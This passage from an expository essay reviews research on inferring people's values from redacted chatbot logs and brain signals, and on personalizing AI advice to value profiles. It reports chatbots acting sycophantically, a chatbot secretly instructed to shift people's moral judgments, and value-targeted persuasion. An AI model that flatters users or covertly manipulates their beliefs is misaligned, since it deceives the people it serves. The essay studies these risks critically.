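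Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested redaction on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who consented to donate them and were paid. They first searched the 1.24 million messages for 20 categories of personal information that Derya Cögendez and colleagues introduced in a 2026 study of personality inference from chat histories. They found such information in 34.5% of the messages.

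Zaman and Garimella then had a language model, Llama 3.3, remove messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as "As a 25 year old woman, what should I do?" The same model predicted each user's traits from the remaining messages. The table compares the model's F1 scores with the scores from always choosing the most common answer.

| Trait | Model | Most common answer |
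|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The model needed only the first 5% of a user's messages for at least half of the users whose country or gender it identified reliably. Some clues were obvious, such as the use of Portuguese, which pointed to Brazil. The paper is inconsistent about whether place names were redacted. Its introduction lists them as redacted, but its methods section describes name detection only as a way to count disclosures. The model may therefore have identified some countries from names that a more thorough redaction would have removed.

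The model also relied on stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of its explanations and found four recurring assumptions: people who discuss technical subjects are men, technically skilled people are Western, fluent English speakers are American, and people with modern interests are young. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but this model's errors were consistent with these assumptions. It labeled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 91% of the time. It didn't place any of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

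Redaction thus failed in two ways: the model exposed traits that users who fit the stereotypes might have thought were hidden, and it mislabeled many users who didn't fit them. If the model labels a Nigerian programmer as American, her nationality stays private, but a company that relied on the prediction would treat her as American.

The model also predicted religion and voting preference for a subgroup of 212 Indian users. Using their ChatGPT histories, it scored 0.71 for religion, with four possible answers, and 0.52 for voting preference, with three. These scores are hard to interpret because Zaman and Garimella don't report the score for always guessing the most common answer. If 80% of the subgroup were Hindu, about the share in India as a whole, labeling everyone Hindu would also score 0.71. The users' YouTube searches gave a higher score for religion (0.83), but ChatGPT histories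 gave the highest for voting preference. The researchers had also collected data on caste but didn't use the model to predict it, because they feared legitimizing caste profiling.

Demographic traits are not values. Knowing that someone is a 50-year-old woman in Pakistan doesn't reveal whether she puts tradition before independence, and people can vote for the same party or follow the same religion for different reasons. Zaman and Garimella's results therefore don't show how accurately a model could infer values from redacted chats. However, their filter wasn't designed to remove statements of values. If Ruth had written "I'd rather earn less than work for a trading firm", it would probably have left the message in.

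## Inferring values from brain signals

A chatbot can profile Ruth only from what she writes, so it has no direct evidence about subjects she never raises. Brain signals might supply that evidence, because people produce them without saying or typing anything. Researchers have used them to decode words, momentary reactions and political leanings, but none of the studies below recovered a profile of Schwartz values.

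### What the devices measure

| Method | What it records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electrical activity, through electrodes on the scalp | The skull blurs the signal, and muscles and eye movements interfere with it |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical activity | Requires a large scanner in a shielded room |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood flow that follow brain activity | Slow, and the person has to lie still in a scanner |
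| Implanted electrodes | Activity of neurons near each electrode | Requires surgery and covers only small areas |

Many consumer headsets use EEG because it is cheap and portable, but its signal is hard to interpret. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decode single words from recordings of 723 people reading or listening. The model did better with MEG than with EEG. fMRI locates activity more precisely but reacts slowly. d’Ascoli and colleagues explain that a single fMRI image reflects all the words a person heard over several seconds.

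### From a signal to a value

Suppose Ruth wears an EEG headset while she rereads the trading firm's offer, and the signal changes when she reaches the salary. A system that concludes from this change that she cares little about wealth has made three inferences, any of which could be wrong.

An AI system that infers a person's values from a brain signal must first infer what her brain did. Blinking or clenching her jaw can also change the signal, and an experiment's design can let a decoder find the right answer without using brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes a test in which word decoders scored clearly above chance on synthetic signals that contained no brain activity. The signal segments were aligned with the words, so their timing alone provided information about the words.

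The system then infers a mental state from the brain activity, but most brain regions take part in many kinds of mental activity. The amygdala, for example, responds to threats but also to other emotionally important things, so activity there wouldn't show whether Ruth felt dread or excitement.

Finally, it infers a lasting value from the mental state. Even if Ruth felt dread, she might have been thinking about the hours she would spend away from her father. Some reactions are also automatic, and a person may reject them once she has thought about them. If each inference were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%).

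Many studies skip the middle of this chain and train a model to predict questionnaire answers directly from brain recordings, much as Kosinski and colleagues did with Facebook likes. Such a model can work even if nobody knows which mental state it is detecting, but not knowing makes it harder to tell when the model will fail on new people. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, an article on law and ethics, asks how reliable these inferences should be before anyone uses them. The answer presumably depends on the use, since mistakes matter less when a headset picks music than when an employer uses one to judge staff.

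### Decoding language

A system that could decode people's inner speech could infer their values from it as it could from a chat. The best-known step in this direction without surgery is a 2023 study by Jerry Tang and colleagues. Three participants each listened to about 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers modeled how each person's brain responded to different words. To decode a new brain recording, the system used a language model to propose continuations of the text and kept those whose predicted brain responses best matched the real ones. The output often captured the gist of a story and sometimes its exact words. The system also worked to some extent when participants silently imagined telling a story.

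The method needed the participants' cooperation. A decoder trained on other people's brains performed poorly, and participants could disrupt a decoder trained on their own by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Even slight head movements can spoil an fMRI recording.

Implants can decode inner speech more accurately. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with severe paralysis or speech loss who had electrodes in the motor cortex, a region that controls movement. Three of them silently said sentences shown on a screen. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong. Two participants tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate was 26% to 54%.

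The researchers also looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked participants to produce. When two participants counted colored shapes, the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise during the task, which suggests they were counting in their heads. Free thought was much harder to decode. For prompts such as "think about your favorite quote from a movie", the decoder produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish this output because they couldn't tell whether it represented what the participants had been thinking.

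A decoder trained only on attempted speech, in which people physically try to talk, also picked up inner speech at rates above chance. Someone who accepted an implant in order to speak could therefore reveal words she had no intention of saying. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards:

- They trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. This worked on stored recordings, but they haven't yet tested it in live use.
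- They locked a decoder for inner speech until the user silently said a keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system judged correctly whether she had said it 98.75% of the time.

Both safeguards control what the decoder outputs, but a company could still store the raw signals and run a different decoder on them later.

The most striking non-surgical results of 2026 come from Meta's Brain2Qwerty, which decodes sentences as people type them. In the first version, 35 volunteers typed sentences they had just memorized. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* that the system got 29% of characters wrong with MEG. The Next Web (2026) reports that it got 65% wrong with EEG. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) describes a second version, which used about 22,000 sentences from nine people, each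 recorded for 10 hours, and got 39% of words wrong.

Timing can't explain the first version's results. *Removing Timing Shortcuts* reports that Brain2Qwerty's accuracy on characters fell from about 35% to 7%, close to chance, when it was given synthetic signals. But a language model accounts for part of the second version's performance. According to *Myovox* (2026), a paper on reading speech from facial muscles, the part that interprets brain signals gets 55% of words wrong by itself. Simple statistics about word sequences reduce this to 43%, and a large language model reduces it to 39%. The language model guesses what people are likely to write, so if the system decoded "I'd rather earn less and stay near my father", some of those words might be plausible guesses rather than Ruth's own.

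Typing is also a deliberate movement, so Brain2Qwerty decodes text that a keyboard would have recorded anyway. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in decoding heard speech, treats typing as a separate problem and notes that error rates for decoding speech without surgery have only recently become significantly better than chance. Ranking a short list of words is an easier test. Yang and Duan (2026), in *MEG2text*, report that their company's system, given the moment each word began, placed the correct word in its top 10 of 50 candidates 64% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. These figures can't be combined into one measure of progress. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that choosing from a list, recovering the gist and transcribing exact words require different tests.

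More data would probably improve decoding. Brain2Qwerty's second version got about 50% of characters wrong with 20 hours of training data and about 25% wrong with 90 hours, and the improvement had not leveled off, according to the news article *text without typing*. For spontaneous thought, however, it is unclear where the data would come from. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Jain (2026) argues that nobody can collect recordings paired with a person's inner monologue, because there is no independent record of what the person was thinking. Jain used silent reading as a substitute, recorded one person for about 49 hours, and decoded words at rates reliably above chance.

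### Political ideology and other attitudes

Political ideology is the closest thing to values that brain researchers have studied well. In 2011, *Political Orientations Are Correlated with Brain Structure in Young Adults*, by Kanai, Feilden and colleagues, reported that liberals tended to have more gray matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in handling conflicting information, and that conservatives tended to have a larger right amygdala. Two years later, *Red Brain, Blue Brain* compared the voter records of 82 people with their brain activity during a gambling-like game. Democrats and Republicans took similar risks but differed in brain activity, so the scans contained information about party that their behavior in the game did not.

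In *Functional connectivity signatures of political ideology* (2022), Yang, Wilson and colleagues tested how well brain scans could predict a person's politics. They used fMRI recordings of 174 adults, mostly of student age, at rest and during eight nonpolitical tasks, such as pressing a button quickly to win money or judging whether faces were male or female. For each person, they measured how closely activity in 268 brain regions rose and fell together. A neural network then used these patterns to predict where people had placed themselves on a six-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

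The table shows how often a model could tell a randomly chosen conservative from a randomly chosen liberal, the same measure used in Kosinski and colleagues' study. Guessing would score 50%. The Facebook result is for party rather than ideology and comes from a different group of people.

| Information used | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Brain scans from one of the four best tasks | 63–67% |
| Parents' conservatism | 73% |
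| All survey answers plus brain scans | 84% |
| Facebook likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | 85% |

Yang and colleagues describe the four best tasks as statistically indistinguishable from parents' conservatism as predictors, but with 174 people, the study may have been too small to separate them. The improvement from 73% to 84% can't be attributed to the scans alone, because the larger model also included other survey answers, such as age, education, income and the politics of the participant's hometown. When the researchers used a statistical method to select the most useful predictors from everything available, it kept three of the scan tasks and ranked them above the parents' views. The scans therefore seem to add something, but they took an hour and a half per person and predicted the answer to only one question, which every participant had been willing to answer.

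The sample also skewed liberal, with 125 liberals and 49 conservatives, only four of whom were very conservative. Ideology, like party, is only indirect evidence of a person's values.

There is less research on values themselves. A review, *In search of the moral-psychological and neuroevolutionary basis of political partisanship*, describes an fMRI study in which young Americans responded to political statements. Agreement with individualist rather than collectivist statements was associated with activity in two regions that also help people understand each other's minds. The review calls the meaning of such differences "not at all clear", and the participants had already revealed their views by responding to the statements. Other researchers have used scans to study the processes involved in moral judgment, but knowing which regions are active while someone weighs a dilemma is different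 from knowing which principle she would put first.

### Brain signals as feedback for AI

Decoding a simple reaction is easier than decoding a value, and engineers have started to use such reactions to train or steer AI systems. When people notice a mistake, their EEG often shows a characteristic pattern within a fraction of a second, the error-related potential. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, turned this pattern into a reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move a can past obstacles such as a cereal box and a lemon:

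*reward = 1 − probability that the EEG shows an error response*

If the classifier estimates an 80% probability of an error response, the robot receives a reward of 0.2. Kim combined this with rewards for completing the task and avoiding collisions. The robot learned about as well as one trained with detailed rewards designed by hand, even with some participants whose error responses the classifier detected only slightly better than chance.

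The EEG came from existing recordings of 12 people watching a real robot make mistakes. Kim replayed these recordings during training, so they contained no reactions to the simulated arm's own movements. The experiment shows that a noisy error signal can guide learning, but not that the robot learned how close to a cereal box any particular person would want it to pass.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as an advantage that people produce error responses automatically and involuntarily, without having to stop and press a button. This is a problem for consent, because people can't easily withhold an involuntary response.

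Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to generative models in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*. Ten people wearing EEG caps each rated 130 images as satisfying or unsatisfying, and a classifier learned to predict the ratings from the roughly two seconds of EEG before they pressed the button. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had discarded trials in which people changed their minds when they rated an image again, so the remaining reactions were probably clearer than those in everyday use.

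In the finished system, whenever the EEG suggested dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and an image generator tried again. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of satisfying images rose from 65% to 92%. But Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first attempts. If every attempt had a 65% chance of success, one retry would be enough to satisfy people 88% of the time, provided the system kept any first image that satisfied them. A comparison with an ordinary "try again" button would show what the EEG contributed. Even a rough signal could be valuable to the intended users, who can't press a button or speak.

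The signal also shows only that a person is dissatisfied, not why. Ruth might dislike a picture of a trading floor because it is badly drawn or because it reminds her of the job she turned down. The researchers chose a yes-or-no signal because they consider decoding open-ended thoughts too unreliable for practical use.

Agreement is even harder to infer from brain signals during conversation. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier of "agreement" on two people who watched a cursor jump toward or away from a target. It was right 67% of the time for one and 64% for the other. The researchers then ran it while an AI voice completed sentences with expected or odd words, such as soup that tasted of mold. Its output fluctuated constantly, even when nothing relevant was happening, and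 they didn't calculate its accuracy in conversation. Even a classifier that worked might detect surprise rather than disagreement. If a chatbot told Ruth that her father could recover fully, she might be surprised without disagreeing.

### Consumer headsets and the size of the threat

Some advocates think products already on sale threaten mental privacy. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write in *Mental privacy* that consumer devices worn on the head can infer inner language, attention, emotion and sexual orientation, among other things. Both are affiliated with the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for new rights to protect the brain.

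They cite no study for the claim about sexual orientation. Their evidence on language includes an experiment in which a system trained on 175 hours of EEG identified almost half of 512 phrases, but people had spoken those phrases aloud. Speaking moves facial muscles, whose signals EEG electrodes also pick up, so the result is little evidence about silent thought. The predictions of political attitudes described above came from fMRI scanners. The review of political partisanship mentions an EEG study that found larger error responses associated with liberal positions, but an average difference between groups is far too little to identify one person's politics with a headset.

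Szoszkiewicz and Yuste's other arguments don't depend on what headsets can reveal today. Neural signals include involuntary reactions that people may not notice in themselves. In a Neurorights Foundation review of 30 companies, 29 kept unrestricted access to customers' neural data, which they could reanalyze with better models. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste therefore favor precaution while the science is uncertain, though they warn against exaggerating the harms.

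Critics reply that no device can read arbitrary thoughts, and that the most impressive decoders need hours of training with a willing participant. They also say that phones, searches and messages already expose much of people's mental lives, so focusing on brain devices could distract from more common intrusions. For values, the current evidence supports the critics. Facebook likes predicted political party at least as well as fMRI predicted ideology, and no EEG study has shown that a headset can reveal as much about Ruth's priorities as a few sentences from her about her father.

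That could change faster for values than for inner speech. Nobody can transcribe a person's stream of thought to train a decoder, but a headset company could ask thousands of customers to fill in the PVQ and look for patterns in their recordings that match their answers. It is unknown whether EEG contains enough information about values for this to work.

Inaccurate inferences could also harm people. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* points out that mental privacy may be at risk both when brain data support conclusions about the mind and when someone makes decisions about a person in the mistaken belief that they do. For example, an employer could pass over an employee for promotion because a headset classified her as disloyal, even if its classifications were no more accurate than chance.

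## How personalized AI uses a value profile

A value profile affects Ruth only when somebody acts on it. Developers mostly want such profiles for personalized alignment, in which a chatbot adapts its behavior to each user's priorities. Supporters argue that a single standard of good behavior for all users already favors some people's values over others'.

### One standard or many

Companies train most chatbots partly on human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to write answers that this second model scores highly. Every user then gets a chatbot with the same habits. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) objected that the ratings typically came from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines from a few developers. They called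 this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". They gave the example of an earlier AI system that favored Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that hiring more raters wouldn't be enough, because the training averages out their disagreements. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, the chatbot learns to be direct with everybody. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't strictly cover chatbot training, as Gârbacea acknowledges, but it supports the broader point that no way of combining preferences is neutral.

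Treating everyone the same is a bigger problem for values than for style. A chatbot that weighed salary against family the same way for everyone would serve many people badly.

Gârbacea reports that personalized models beat ordinary ones by 15–30% on a benchmark called LaMP. LaMP tests whether a model can write reviews or emails the way a particular user does, so this result is little evidence that personalized advice about values is better.

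Critics reply that if every user has a different chatbot, nobody can audit its behavior or hold the company to a common standard. Both papers propose limits on what may vary. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers: the law forbids some content for everyone, each company sets its own rules within the law, and users decide the rest. Gârbacea would let users choose tone, length and format but keep factual accuracy and safety the same for all. Personalization on value-laden topics, such as Ruth's question about the two jobs, would require safeguards like letting users see and correct what the system has learned.

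Gârbacea also concedes that personalization has serious drawbacks for privacy and autonomy. It requires intimate information about people's beliefs, moods and vulnerabilities, some of it inferred. It might also gradually shift users toward preferences that are profitable for the company, and then treat them as the users' own. Even an honest system could fit a person's current values so comfortably that she never reconsiders them. For example, a chatbot that knew Ruth cared little for tradition might draft her apology about the festival so smoothly that she never asked herself whether she wanted to go.

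Gârbacea responds to the charge that detailed profiles invite manipulation by arguing that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is manipulation too. This is the weakest part of the case. A uniform chatbot may push people toward majority tastes, but it doesn't reveal which arguments would work on Ruth in particular.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can learn about a user, through explicit signals, such as a preference she states, and through inferences from her conversations. Explicit signals require her to reflect and take part, but they take effort, most of which would fall to people whom the default serves badly. Inferences require no effort from her, but they carry a greater risk of profiling and of sorting people into categories without their consent. Kirk and colleagues don't assume that users would endorse the result on reflection, especially when it rests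 on inference.

### From a profile to an answer

Another objection is that preferences are too unstable a basis for personalization, because they change with mood and context. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, respond by personalizing on values, which are more stable. They used Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) answers from a representative sample of 959 people in the US. They tested 152 of these profiles, eight for each of the questionnaire's 19 values, chosen to differ from each other as much as possible.

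A profile has 19 scores, but most questions involve only a few values. A language model therefore first rates each value's relevance to the question as 0 (irrelevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 1 (central). The system multiplies this by the person's weight for the value, which is her centered PVQ score:

*score = profile weight × relevance*

The answer should then stress the two values with the highest scores and play down at most two relevant values with negative weights, which the person holds less strongly than her average. If no value is relevant, as when Ruth asks about a spreadsheet formula, the system does not change the answer.

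Suppose the wetlands company offers Ruth the chance to lead a restoration project. It would be a promotion, but on a temporary contract, and the work starts on the day of a religious festival. The system might score her question like this:

| Value | Profile weight | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Achievement | +0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Security | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
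| Tradition | −1.1 | 1 | −1.1 |

The answer would stress universalism and achievement and play down tradition, so it would probably encourage her to accept.

An error in one relevance rating could change the advice even if the profile were perfect. Suppose Ruth mentioned the festival but not her parents, and the model rated caring for people close to her as irrelevant. Her weight for caring is +1.37, so a relevance of 0.5 would have given it a score of about 0.69, the highest of all. Achievement would have dropped out of the top two, and the chatbot might have suggested asking for a later start date.

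Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried three ways of getting the selected values into the answer:

- Targeted prompting adds hidden instructions that name and define the values to stress and the values to play down.
- Activation steering changes the model's internal numerical state as it writes, pushing it in a direction that the researchers computed by comparing answers that express a value with answers that don't.
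- Fine-tuning trains a small add-on to the model for each value, using pairs of answers in which one expresses the value and the other doesn't.

The researchers compared these methods with three baselines: a model given no information about the user, one given her age, gender, party and ethnicity, and one given her full value profile. They tested the methods and baselines on 132 dilemmas that a language model had written to set two values against each other. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and GPT-4o rated the answer's logic. The researchers then calculated how well the order of the value ratings matched the user's profile.

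| What the model received | Match with profile (rank correlation) | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Targeted prompting | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Targeted prompting and steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Targeted prompting and fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Age, gender, party and ethnicity barely improved the match, so they were a poor substitute for asking people about their values. Giving the model a few relevant values worked better than giving it all 19. The model that writes the answer may therefore need only a small part of a profile, although another part of the system still has to store all of it.

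Targeted prompting also raised the match from 0.06 to 0.35 on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This prompting requires no access to the model's internals, so a company with users' profiles could apply it to another company's chatbot.

Human readers noticed a much smaller difference than these correlations suggest. When 51 people rated answers on a six-point scale, the targeted values averaged 4.44 in ordinary answers and 4.62 in answers from targeted prompting. That study left out the two stronger methods because readers might have reacted to changes in writing style. A second group of readers gave the fine-tuned answers 3.88 for logic, higher than the automatic judge's 3.41. Neither group judged whether personalized advice had helped them with their own decisions, so the benefit to users remains an assumption.

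The match was also closer for some people than for others. With prompting and fine-tuning, it was 0.61 for people whose top value was protecting nature but 0.41 for people whose top value was power over others. The unpersonalized model scored 0.24 for the first group and −0.04 for the second, so personalization narrowed the gap from 0.28 to 0.20. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's ordinary training makes it cautious and considerate, and therefore less able to express self-interested priorities.

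In one test dilemma, the writer has been offered a six-month residency to produce a series about street vendors. But three older neighbors rely on the writer for medicine deliveries and rides, and a sister with newborn twins needs help at night. The model given only demographics advised staying. The writer's profile ranked achievement, independence and wealth highest, and the personalized versions favored the residency.

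The dilemma was the same each time, so the profile alone reversed the advice. The reversal could harm the neighbors, who had no say in it. Gârbacea would not extend personalization to behavior that harms others, but most serious decisions about work and family affect other people, so that line would be hard to draw.

The prompts also instructed the model not to name the values in its answer, but it sometimes did. One answer about the residency mentioned the user's "strong emphasis on achievement, self-direction, and power resources". When the model follows the instruction, a user can't tell from the advice that a profile shaped it.

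Conflicts like these seem fairly common in requests for advice, though such requests are a small share of what people ask. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening messages to chatbots and found 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved a clear conflict between values.

All of these profiles came from questionnaires. If a system used inferred profiles instead, errors in those profiles would affect its advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard informed, revocable consent as a precondition for responsible use of either kind of profile.

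### Measured costs

Personal information can also make answers worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, developed a test called PRISK and ran it on 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. Each model answered questions with no personal context, with a user profile, with memories of past conversations, and with both. The profiles covered age, work, finances, health, mood and a stated preference, but not Schwartz values. The test looked for three problems:

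- **Irrelevant personalization** is the use of personal facts that have no bearing on the question. Asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a retired police officer that GDP was like a city's crime statistics. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a question about the meaning of "liquidity" by offering condolences for a grandparent, because the profile mentioned an inheritance.
- **Preference narrowing** is leaving out options that would be useful to the person. The researchers pooled the answers that models gave to 50 different users, marked which options would help each one, and counted how many of these each user received.
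- **Sycophancy** is siding with the user at the expense of accuracy or neutrality. Some of the tests used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and other users had decided that they had.

The table shows averages over the 13 models. Higher scores are better, and 100 is the maximum.

| | No context | Memories | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal facts | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
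| Including useful options | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

Profiles hurt performance more than memories did on all three measures, but models differed widely. Given both, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 96.5 on avoiding irrelevant facts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

The first test asked only questions for which the user's background couldn't matter, so the scores don't show how often such lapses occur in everyday use. The relevance ratings in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method are designed to prevent such errors, because a question about GDP would activate no values. Wang and colleagues tried a similar remedy by having models first consider whether the personal information was necessary. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for irrelevant facts from 15.6 to 91, but its score for useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9.

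Sycophancy is harder to separate from successful personalization. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. An answer that depends on the user's preferences is a failure if she asks whether she treated a friend badly, but it may be what she wants if she is choosing between two jobs. The residency example would count as a success for Poole and Jahanbakhsh but might count as sycophancy under PRISK, which measures how far an answer moves from a general one toward the user's preferences. Wang and colleagues accept that such changes can be desirable in some settings.

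PRISK tests what models write, not how people respond to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had a summary of a long survey the participant had completed. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and personalization made no significant difference to this. It also didn't lead them to accept more impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance.

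People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations increased the number of personal details they shared faster than the control group did, although they didn't report more intimate conversations. Each personalized conversation could therefore give the system more material for personalizing the next. The models used only what participants had stated, and Akbulut and colleagues call the effects of inferred attributes an important gap in the research.

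### From advice to persuasion

The scoring method works equally well for someone who wants to influence Ruth. If the trading firm had her profile, it could run the same calculation on its job offer, find that universalism scored highest, and have a chatbot describe the firm's investments in clean energy. Only the instruction would change, from advising her in line with her values to persuading her by appealing to them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that their method can't prevent this, and that the companies deploying it have to provide safeguards, such as telling users when content is tailored to their values.

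How much tailoring adds to persuasion is disputed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic facts about the opponent, such as gender, age and political affiliation. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, GPT-4 with these facts had 82% higher odds of increasing its opponent's agreement than a human debater. If a human succeeded half the time, for example, GPT-4 would succeed about 65% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

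The review concludes that personalization was crucial, but both figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters. The best measure of what the personal facts added would be a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared personalization with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive on political issues. They tailored arguments to people's demographics or initial opinions, using both prompts and additional training. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, tailoring had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy.

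The two studies are compatible. Personal facts may give GPT-4 an edge over a human opponent and still matter less than a better model or strategy. Even a small effect could be useful to a campaign that reaches millions of people. For a company trying to persuade Ruth, though, Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of chatbot matters more than a file of basic facts about her.

A value profile might add more than demographic facts, since values improved Poole and Jahanbakhsh's answers much more than demographics, which barely helped. The closest evidence is a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues (also described by Akbulut and colleagues), although it used psychological profiles, such as personality or political ideology, rather than rankings of values. Messages that ChatGPT matched to people's profiles influenced them more than unmatched messages, including how much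 they were willing to pay for a product.

Chatbots may also be able to shift people's moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were. In one case, a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly. Each participant then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral, non-moral conversation.

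The first chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Ratings that it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and were at 6.8 when 47 of the participants returned about two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7 at the follow-up, though only 26 people had suitable cases. Ratings in the control cases barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that the participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

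The result is harder to interpret because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people repeat them, whatever happens in between. The control cases started with averages between 5 and 6, so they would show little of this effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation.

The study also measured judgments about particular acts. Someone can become more forgiving of one manager's favoritism without changing how much she values fairness. The chatbot's influence on how severely participants wanted to punish people was weak and inconsistent.

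The experiment can't show whether knowing participants' values, inferred or stated, would have made the chatbot's arguments more effective, because no group talked to a persuasive chatbot that had a value profile. The only personal information the chatbot used was the participant's starting rating, which the participant had just supplied and which determined the direction of the argument. To test whether a profile matters, researchers would need to give some people arguments matched to their own inferred values and others arguments matched to a stranger's.

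## Whether inferring someone's values wrongs them

A company that used Ruth's value profile to trick her into a bad decision would clearly wrong her. It is less clear whether the company wrongs her just by inferring the profile. Philosophers have debated this mainly as a question about the moral right to privacy, which may be wider or narrower than legal privacy rights.

### The Inference Principle

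*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends the most permissive answer, the Inference Principle. Under this principle, anyone who obtained information without wrongdoing can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

In one example, Smith tells a doctor called Tom that he is on dialysis at home. Smith doesn't know that dialysis implies failing kidneys, and he wouldn't want Tom to know that his are failing. Tom infers it from what he has read in textbooks. In another example, Jones talks about his pickup truck to his neighbor Tim, a data scientist. Tim trains a model on public data, finds that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican, and has the computer calculate how likely Jones is to do so. Jones had wanted to keep his politics to himself. Mainz thinks that neither Tom nor Tim violates a right. Ruth's profile resembles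 the truck case because it combines what she told the chatbot with patterns that a model learned from other people.

Applied to Ruth, the argument has five premises:

1. Ruth gave the company her messages voluntarily, so it holds them legitimately.
2. The company learned legitimately which values tend to go with such messages.
3. Drawing a conclusion from information one holds legitimately is a legitimate step.
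4. Whatever arises from an unobjectionable situation by unobjectionable steps is itself unobjectionable.
5. Merely knowing something about Ruth cannot violate her right to privacy.

The idea about unobjectionable steps resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. The claim about mere knowledge comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote in 1975 that people can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at or listening to him, but not by "simply knowing something about him".

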